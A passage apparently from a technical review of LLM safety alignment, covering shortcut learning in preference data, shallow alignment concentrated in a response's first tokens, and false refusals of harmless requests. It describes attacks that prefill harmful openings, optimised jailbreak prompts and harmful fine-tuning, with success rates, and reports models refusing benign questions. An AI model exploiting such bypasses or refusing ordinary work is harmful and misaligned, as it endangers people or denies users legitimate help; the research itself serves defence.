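Wang and colleagues suspected a shortcut because of the training loss. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model being trained wrote both responses, the loss fell slowly and stayed much higher. A policy that can tell the two models' responses apart already ranks the pairs correctly, so it has little left to learn from the content.

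The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to separate chosen from rejected responses. Its scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores for self-generated pairs overlapped considerably.

Easy separation doesn't prove that the difference is superficial. If GPT-4o had refused every harmful request and the other model had complied, a linear classifier could also separate their responses, and the policy would have learned to refuse harmful requests, as its developers wanted. But the trained models often did not refuse them. The low loss and the high attack success rate together are therefore better evidence of a shortcut than either is alone.

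Across all models and sources, attack success was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn surface patterns from very easy pairs, while very hard pairs contain too little information about safety. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the sources differ in more than separability.

### The search for the surface feature

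If the models learned a shortcut, removing it from the data should make them safer. Wang and colleagues tried this with the pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, starting from an attack success rate of 51 per cent:

- Length: the self-generated responses were much longer on average. Matching the average lengths changed the rate to 49 per cent.
- Format: the self-generated responses contained speaker labels, list symbols and markers for missing input or output. Deleting these changed it to 60 per cent.
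- Relevance: GPT-4 scored how closely each response addressed the prompt. Keeping only pairs with equal scores changed it to 53 per cent.

With 100 test prompts, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. None of the features the researchers named explains the failure.

That result weakens the shortcut explanation without ruling it out. The researchers removed one feature at a time, but many small differences between two writers can together still identify them. Matching average lengths also leaves length differences within individual pairs. Curci and colleagues chose not to test the explanation directly on their own large dataset because the relevant features vary by topic and nobody could list them in advance, which also makes the explanation very hard to refute.

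### Whether a model learns better from its own responses

Wang and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Training on the original human-labelled pairs, which contain none of the trained model's responses, led to an average attack success rate of 26 per cent. That is about half the rate for the GPT-4o pairs, in which every rejected response came from the trained model.

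The larger gap in attack success is between ways of assigning labels. In the first three rows of the table, the label depends only on which model wrote the response, and attack success averages 54 to 57 per cent. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared the responses, and attack success averages 14 to 28 per cent. The models may have learned authorship as a shortcut, but a simpler possible explanation is that the labels in the first three rows contained less information about safety, because nobody checked that the chosen response was the safer one.

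Self-generated pairs still outperformed pairs from the pool of 11 models by 8 points on average, although a reward model assigned the labels in both cases. Other experiments suggest that a model's own responses have some advantage even when authorship cannot predict the label. *CroCo* (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on pairs generated by a different model, aya-3B. The benchmark gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, far smaller than with EuroLLM's own responses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used no preference pairs. A model generated responses during training, and a copy of it with extra safety instructions corrected each token. This balanced safety and reasoning better than training on either a stronger model's answers or a fixed set of the model's own answers.

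Whether preference training works better with a model's own responses depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own responses with existing ones from other models, using the same preference model to label both. One round of DPO raised Llama 3's length-controlled win rate by 9.5 points with its own responses and by 3.1 with the existing ones. Zephyr, a version of Mistral, gained 5.6 points with its own responses and 12.7 with the existing ones. After Zephyr had trained on the existing responses, it too gained more from its own. These tests measured general helpfulness, so the results may not carry over to safety.

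Curci and colleagues tested authorship more directly by varying the writers without adding a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew each pair from two different tiers, so the same model could write chosen responses in some pairs and rejected ones in others. The average benchmark gain for Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.8 points with data from a single pair of models to 2.0 with the varied data, and the gain for a small Qwen2 model rose from 0.6 to 1.5. A third model improved slightly and a fourth did not. Data with a judge's labels still worked much better. The quality gap within each pair may also have changed, so authorship probably explains only part of the improvement.

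These results are compatible with the title *More is Less*, because Wang and colleagues also found that a pool of 11 models worked better than a fixed pairing with GPT-4o. Adding a second model does the most harm when each model's responses always get the same label.

### Behaviour that no single pair shows

Blank and colleagues traced Olmo 3's habit of abandoning correct answers under challenge to the models that wrote its preference data. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer in 12 per cent of cases before DPO and 32 per cent after.

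Nearly half of the DPO data, 125,000 pairs, had chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When the researchers trained Olmo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The texts were identical in both runs, so the change must come from which model's responses were labelled as chosen. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of source models, the log-ratio of the two source models' rates of giving in explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates.

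Reading the data would not have revealed this. In the full dataset, which also includes pairs with GPT-assigned labels, only 11 conversations contained a factual correction by the user, and no model gave up a correct answer in any of them. Agreement with the user's opinion was about equally common in chosen and rejected responses, at 5.9 and 6.4 per cent. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it.

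This is stronger evidence than the safety experiments provide that a policy can learn a general difference between two writers, though it covers only one behaviour in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It is also consistent with the failure of Wang and colleagues' three controls, since a slight difference present throughout the dataset would remain after any one feature was removed.

### Model identity in human preference data

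When people compare responses from many models, some models win more often, so knowing which model wrote a response can help predict the label, even though it doesn't determine it. *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models had written the descriptions, and a simple word-based classifier could identify the writer 99.5 per cent of the time.

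A second classifier, given only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them, scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model with access to the video, sound and text scored 66.8. When people had preferred the description from the model that usually lost, trained judge models still chose the usual winner's description in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Matching the lengths of the descriptions hardly changed the comparison. The usual winner may write better descriptions, but a judge can score 65.8 without checking either description against the video.

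Verhoeven and colleagues, who found that the writer's identity was the strongest predictor of a reward model's success, also measured which preferences the model had to memorise. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, compares the model's predictions for a pair that it has seen with its predictions for the same pair when it has not:

memorization = average P(correct | pair in training data) − average P(correct | pair held out)

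P is the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. Memorization is the average P when the pair is in training minus the average when it is not, so averages of 0.9 and 0.4 give a memorization of 0.5. A value near zero can mean that the model gets the pair right in both cases or wrong in both, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 training subsets and absent from the other five. The researchers kept all pairs from one user together, so the model could not learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to held-out pairs.

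They used two datasets of conversations:

- PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users. In the first turn of each conversation, users compared responses from up to four of 21 models.
- Community has 137,000 pairs in the English subset used here, from about 770 users. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the responses.

In PRISM, the reward models learned a ranking of the 21 writer models that closely matched people's average preferences, so they did well when a popular model won and badly on unseen pairs in which it lost. Performance fell much less when such pairs were in the training data, which suggests that the reward models memorised these exceptions. Knowing which models usually win helps within PRISM, but is little help in judging a new model or choosing the better of two answers from the same model.

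Using a single writer removes this cue, but Community had a different artifact. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second recruitment wave, added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics, and concluded that the models memorised a trait tied to recruitment. Since education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, the worse performance may also reflect a real difference in the group's preferences.

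In both datasets, the reward models memorised pairs where the user strongly preferred one response much more than close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since a good model should get the clear cases right without having seen them. For PRISM, part of this effect comes from the training loss, which included the strength of each preference.

Length had much the same effect as in earlier studies. The reward models correctly predicted unseen pairs in which the longer or more complex response had won, but had to memorise many of the pairs in which it had lost. Similarly, they easily recognised a winning response that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which a refusal had won. These are statistical associations from reward models with 1 billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with 3 billion gave similar results. They suggest a weakness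 in safety training, because a reward model that has only memorised when to prefer a refusal may fail to prefer one for a new harmful request.

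## The first words of a response

Most refusals are recognisable from their first few words, which makes another shortcut possible. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the opening of a response largely determines the rest. A model can therefore do well on ordinary tests even if safety training has changed little more than how its responses begin.

A model produces one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

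π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose the first token of a harmful response has a probability of 0.5, and every later token then follows with certainty. Training that lowers the first token's probability to 0.001 also lowers the probability of the whole response to 0.001, so the model looks safe. But the later tokens still have a probability of 1 once the first appears, so if a response starts with that token, the rest of the harmful text follows as before.

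### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They first tested how much a response's opening affects its harmfulness in models without safety training. They used the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had learned only to predict text, and started each response to 330 harmful instructions with a refusal phrase. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

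| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so a policy could become nearly as safe as a trained chat model, at least on this test, by learning a few opening phrases. The chat versions do rely on very few. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 per cent of its responses to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

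To find where training had changed the models, the researchers took harmful answers from another model and compared the chat and base versions at every position k:

D(k) = KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

The KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 some 20 tokens later.

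These curves are weaker evidence about safety than they look, because chat training also changes style. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that a base model favoured more than its chat version did, most were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. The divergence also declines over the course of harmless responses.

The models' behaviour is better evidence. When a response already contained some harmful text, the chat models answered harmfully more than 50 per cent of the time, up from almost zero. Several kinds of attack exploit this dependence on the first words by making the model less likely to open with a refusal.

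Qi, Panda and colleagues blame a gap in the training data. People who write demonstrations put the refusal first, and nobody writes half a harmful answer and then refuses. RLHF does not fill the gap because it scores the policy's own responses, and once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare for the reward to correct what follows.

Further training can quickly undo the learned opening. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the probabilities of those tokens changed the most.

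### Why training concentrates on the opening

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to autoregressive consistency, a property of text prediction. A model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small ε, there is a position after which it always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. In other words, once a text has taken a direction, the model is nearly certain how it continues.

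The model learns little from tokens it already predicts with such certainty. The loss for one token is −log p, where p is the token's probability, and its derivative with respect to the token's score before normalisation is p − 1. Training therefore raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a refusal's first token with p = 0.01 but only 0.01 for a later token with p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They bound how much the next-token probabilities can respond to changes in the scores (the sum of the squared derivatives is below 2ε), and show that predictions at late positions stay close to the base model's over many updates.

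The proof needs strong conditions. It limits the total change training can make to the model, so it covers gentle fine-tuning but not every run. Real models also meet the definition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. But with ε = 0.5 their bound is 1, which the sum can never exceed anyway. The measurements support the claim that the model learns less from later tokens, but not that it learns almost nothing from them.

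A second explanation starts from the reward. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that lowers the expected harm of whole responses. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. The gradient from position t is then an average of

Cov( hₜ , ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The covariance measures whether choosing one token over another changes the expected harm. If the first k tokens determine whether a response is harmful, no later choice changes the expected harm, so all later positions contribute exactly zero. Young calls this point the harm horizon.

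For responses without a sharp horizon, Young measures how much each position matters by its harm information, Iₜ, the average of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)², where hₜ is the expected harm given the first t tokens. These values add up to the total variance in harm. If half of all responses open with a refusal and are harmless, and 90 per cent of the others are harmful, the expected harm is 0.45 before the first token and either 0 or 0.9 after it. I₁ is therefore 0.45² = 0.2025. The total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the first token accounts for 82 per cent of it.

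Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, so optimising that objective better would not make alignment deeper. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a simplified model, because the analysis of the final state treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so a change to the opening can also affect later text. Bach and colleagues give a third, less formal account, in which the training signal weakens because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones. The three accounts could all be partly right.

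Lyu and colleagues' account also predicts that a model will be vulnerable throughout a response, even after it has begun to refuse, because it continues whatever direction the text has taken. They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. When harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, both models went on to answer harmfully in more than 75 per cent of cases.

### Training on the first part of each response

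General preference data also carries much of its signal early in the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every pair to the same share of their length, kept the original label, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. Each model started from a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The table gives their RewardBench scores in per cent.

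| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Deleting half of every response barely hurt performance, and with the RLHFlow collection it improved performance. That improvement came entirely from the reasoning category, which rose from 59.8 to 83.7 while the other categories fell or barely changed. The Skywork model's reasoning score rose and fell as the cuts got deeper, from 70.4 to 77.7, 81.0, 70.6 and 74.5. Differences of a few points between neighbouring columns may therefore be noise, but the overall pattern holds in all four datasets.

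In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the average accuracy across helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness was 88 per cent with full responses, 87 per cent with the first 40 per cent of each response, and 70.5 per cent with the first 10 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

DPO gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B started with a length-controlled win rate of 21.5 per cent on AlpacaEval. After DPO, the win rate was 24.9 per cent with full Skywork responses, 25.2 with the first half of each response, 23.5 with the first third and 21.1 with the first quarter. Training on full responses added only 3.4 points, so this test is too coarse to rank the milder truncations.

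The researchers also compared a different DPO model with the model it was trained from, using 1,000 ordinary instructions. The KL divergence was again high at the start of the response and fell as the response went on. They then let the DPO model write only the beginning of each response and the original model write the rest. This gave a better balance between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models' probabilities throughout.

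### Artifact or good beginning

Good answers may start better than bad ones, because a writer who misunderstands the question usually shows it in the first sentences, and one who knows the answer can state it there. Qi, Qiu and colleagues first thought the effect might come from language models generating text one token at a time, as they had for the responses in the first three datasets. To test this, they included SHP, in which people wrote both the responses and the labels. The effect was just as strong there, so machine-written text cannot be the only cause. They concluded that the cause probably lies in the structure of responses.

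But their experiments cannot show that the early signal is about quality. The researchers cut both responses by the same proportion, so the longer response in each pair was still longer. Formatting and traces of the writer's identity also survive in the first half of a text. A reward model could therefore have learned the shortcuts of the previous three cases from the shortened data. The second half may also be informative even if the first half is sufficient, since the two may repeat the same evidence. Training on second halves alone would help settle this. The researchers also warn that training on shortened data may improve scores while moving models further from what people value.

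For refusals, deciding early is also desirable, because a model that refuses after a page of dangerous instructions has refused too late. The shortcut is to let the rest of the response depend on its opening rather than on whether the text is harmful. Unlike a model that tracks harm, a model that has learned only to open with a refusal has not learned to stop partway through a harmful response that began without one.

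In a baseline test, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) placed a refusal phrase at the start of every response from Llama 3.1 8B. The model's safety score on harmful requests from AdvBench was 99.0 per cent, but its refusal rate rose from 10 to 29 per cent on one set of harmless requests and from 11 to 24 per cent on another. The opening can therefore cause a refusal that the request does not call for. It does not fully determine the response, since the model still seems to have answered most of the harmless requests.

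### Training a model to recover

Qi, Panda and colleagues filled the gap in the data with examples they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. No person would naturally write such incoherent text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. The refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original responses. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

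| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Response already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically optimised prompts (HEx-PHI) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automatically optimised prompts (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although less so in several cases.

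Optimised prompts still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, and later work found that the protection also weakens as the harmful beginning gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been given recovery training. When a response already contained 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest beginning in Qi, Panda and colleagues' examples, the model refused in 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. The ordinary version almost never refused, so recovery training still helped a great deal at that depth but no longer protected the model reliably. These figures count only refusals that contain a standard phrase and appear within the next 50 tokens.

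To study the position of harmful text in a response, Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of further training Llama 2 7B Chat: on plain refusals, on refusals after a harmful beginning, and on refusals after harmful text at any point in the response. For the last method, they tried 32 positions per example and trained on the one where the model most strongly favoured a harmful continuation. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

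| Training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Partway through, 25 | Partway through, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training to recover at the start carried over partly to later positions, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a fixed pattern. Training at any point did much better at later positions and about as well at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both showed the same advantage at later positions, but with 100 tokens at the start, Gemma's success rate was higher after training at any point (29.2 per cent) than after training at the start (22.6 per cent). Lyu and colleagues present their method as a first attempt, not a finished defence.

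Young's analysis gives a reason why recovery examples work. They create a training signal after the harm horizon, where the usual objective provides none. Young's version adds a penalty whenever the model fails to produce a recovery token such as "Sorry" after a harmful beginning. If the base model would produce one with probability p₀, the best policy beyond the horizon does so with probability

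p = σ( log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + b )

where b is the strength of the penalty at that position. With p₀ = 0.01 and b = 5, the probability rises to 0.60. The penalty rewards particular words, however, so a model could satisfy it by learning another surface pattern.

### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning damages safety mainly by changing the first few tokens, holding those tokens in place should help. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a loss that compares the model with its original aligned version at each position t:

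loss = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ log[ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] )

The two models start out identical, so every token initially has the same influence as in ordinary fine-tuning. As training raises a token's probability, its influence shrinks, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all others. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, its influence is 2 per cent of normal with β = 2 and 89 per cent with β = 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore change the opening only a little but the rest of the response almost freely.

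After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 88.9 per cent of harmful requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6 per cent with the constrained one. Gemma answered 81.6 and 1.9 per cent. The constraint also helped when the new data was harmless. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent with the ordinary loss, but only to 3.2 per cent with the constrained one, which produced summaries nearly as good. The constraint caused a larger loss in performance on school math problems for Llama, whose accuracy was 37.4 per cent with it and 41.7 per cent without it. It did not lower Gemma's accuracy.

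Protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the safety in these models, which is also good evidence that it depended on the opening. The defence suits companies that fine-tune models on a customer's behalf, but someone who has the model's weights can use the ordinary loss instead.

### Later methods

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later combined recovery training with changes to the model's internal activity. Earlier research had found a refusal direction, a pattern in that activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse, and removing it suppresses refusals. Xie and colleagues removed it at random layers and positions during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on it. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is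 the refusal rate for 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Further training | Harmful beginning | Request disguised as code | Optimised prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 82.7 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 39.5 |
| With recovery examples | 3.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Recovery examples and direction removal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 28.5 |

Plain refusal training hardly helped against harmful beginnings, where the original model's rate was 86.8 per cent. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the rate from 30.1 to 64.5 per cent. Adding more of the usual refusal examples can therefore strengthen a model's habit of opening with a refusal without making the rest of the response safer.

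Recovery examples solved that problem but left the model open to other attacks, so the opening explains only part of its weakness. The examples were still necessary with the new method, which failed against harmful beginnings in 83.7 per cent of cases without them. The full method lowered Llama 3's accuracy on math problems from 75.4 to 72.4 per cent and its score for chat quality from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. When the full method was used on a Mistral model, 73.5 per cent of requests disguised as code still succeeded.

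Bach and colleagues trained models to give lower scores to tokens that the base version preferred in harmful contexts. On Llama 2 7B Chat, this cut the success rate of attacks that start the response with harmful text from 23.0 to 0.5 per cent, but recovery examples had already cut it to 0.8. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) taught safety in stages and measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in harmful responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Even the baseline therefore changed the later tokens considerably.

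Other methods do not change the model's weights. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues interrupt a response at intervals and insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then often refuses, even in the middle of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95 per cent of the time after 500 harmful tokens. The marker seems to return the model to the position where it learned to refuse.

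A simple classifier based on the model's internal activity at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy. When used to stop harmful responses, it caught nearly all of them up to 2,500 tokens in, with almost no false alarms on ordinary benchmarks. The models therefore contained the information that a response was harmful but continued it anyway, as one would expect from a shortcut.

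*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shortcut as a defence. The method makes every new response begin with a token that opened one of the model's earlier refusals, usually "I". Against one set of optimised prompts, this lowered the attack success rate for the open model Vicuna from 98 per cent to zero. It worked less well against requests hidden in a fictional or technical setting, which still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, down from 96.

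Gu and colleagues call the loss in usefulness extremely marginal, which fits their math results but not all their other results. Qwen2.5's score on a programming test fell from 72.0 to 63.4 per cent, and Gemma 2 9B refused 20.8 per cent of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 12.0 per cent.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to decide early, but only after writing an explicit assessment of the request. The decision then determines the response. The divergence caused by this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, whereas in shallow alignment it is concentrated in the first few tokens. The model's safety therefore no longer depends on the wording of a refusal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence for general prompts. This shows that the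 training changed later tokens mainly on safety prompts, though a large divergence does not by itself make a response safe.

### Whether newer models depend on the opening

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found the pattern in models released after 2024. When the response began with 25 tokens of harmful text, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25 per cent after 100 tokens.

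Evidence about more recent models is thinner. Gu and colleagues found that every refusal they sampled from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I", and took this as a sign that advanced models still use the shortcut. But "I" is a natural way to begin a refusal, and a uniform opening does not show that the rest of the response depends on it. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, describes current models as shallow, but cites 2024 work by Qi, Panda and colleagues for the claim. Only a test that changes the opening can show whether a model still relies on it, and none of these studies included such a test on the strongest models of late 2026.

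## Standard refusal sentences and the refusal of harmless requests

A fixed opening can also make a model refuse too often. "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" differ in one word, and a model that has learned to apologise whenever a request contains "blow up" will decline both. The second refusal is called a false refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces part of the problem to the refusal statement, the short standard sentence that begins most refusals in safety data. Models trained on the reasons for refusing, with that sentence removed, answered many more harmless requests and only a few more harmful ones.

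### Test sets for false refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others describe an act that is harmless because of its target or setting, such as gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft, or ask for definitions and historical facts. Another 200 questions change a few words to make the request harmful, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. These identify models that do well on the harmless questions only because they answer everything.

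Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions. It partly refused another 22 per cent, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport before suggesting ways to do it. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14 per cent and partly refused 16 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused 6 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused almost none, but it answered most of the harmful questions.

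Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusal of harmless requests to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word like "killing" rather than to the sentence around it. They suspected that such words had appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but could not check because Meta had not published Llama 2's training data.

A second test set, OKTest, comes from *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024). According to *aiXamine* (2025), OKTest's makers collected more than 1,000 harmful words, had GPT-4 write questions containing them, and checked by hand that the 350 questions they kept were harmless. Both sets contain only questions chosen to look risky, so a model that refuses 30 per cent of them would refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests.

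### Separating the statement from the reasons

Kim and Kim fine-tuned the base versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals. In a sample from the public dataset that supplied the refusals, 222 of 256 responses opened with a refusal statement and then gave reasons. Kim and Kim used a larger Llama model to rewrite all the training responses into this form and then to produce variants of them, changing as little of the wording as possible.

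One group of variants moved the statement to the middle or the end. Another kept only the statement or only the reasons. In a third, the reasons either named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") or referred to it generically ("this kind of behavior"). The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered after training on each variant.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
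|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement in the middle | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement last | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Statement alone | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons alone | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons alone, generic | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons alone, naming the act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing one sentence from 256 training examples raised Llama's answer rate on XSTest questions by 32 percentage points and the other three models' rates by 24 to 28 points. Naming the requested act helped all four models more than giving generic reasons did, presumably because it shows the model what was wrong with the request.

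Length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of the reasons, which made the responses about as short as the statement alone, Llama answered 74 per cent of the XSTest questions. The gap widened with more data. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of questions Llama answered fell from 48 to 16 per cent after training on the statement alone, but stayed at about 70 per cent after training on the reasons alone. The gap also appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and without any fine-tuning when the researchers changed only the example refusals in a prompt.

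### The cost in safety

MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, so Llama's rise from 2 to 6 per cent amounts to four more harmful answers, which alone could be chance. But Kim and Kim tested four models with four sizes of safety dataset, and in 13 of the 16 comparisons, the models trained on reasons alone answered more MaliciousInstruct requests than those trained on the statement and reasons. The average difference was small, between two and three points, but it looks real. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses from the original 256-example runs, the difference was at most two points.

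On four benchmarks that include disguised or adversarial requests, the models trained on reasons alone did no worse than those trained with the statement. Llama gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of these requests when trained on reasons alone, 21 per cent when the statement was included and 25 per cent with the statement alone. General ability did not change consistently. Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 47 per cent with reasons alone and 52 per cent with the statement included, while Mistral's was 51 and 47 per cent.

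### Whether the sentence becomes tied to risky words

Kim and Kim propose that a prompt carries two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. In harmful training requests, both indicate harm. If the response is always the same refusal sentence, the model can produce it by reacting to the wording alone, and it learns to associate the sentence with words such as "kill". Reasons for refusing differ between requests, so if the response includes them, the model has to use more of the request to predict it.

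Their first piece of evidence is the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response, measured as entropy:

H = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

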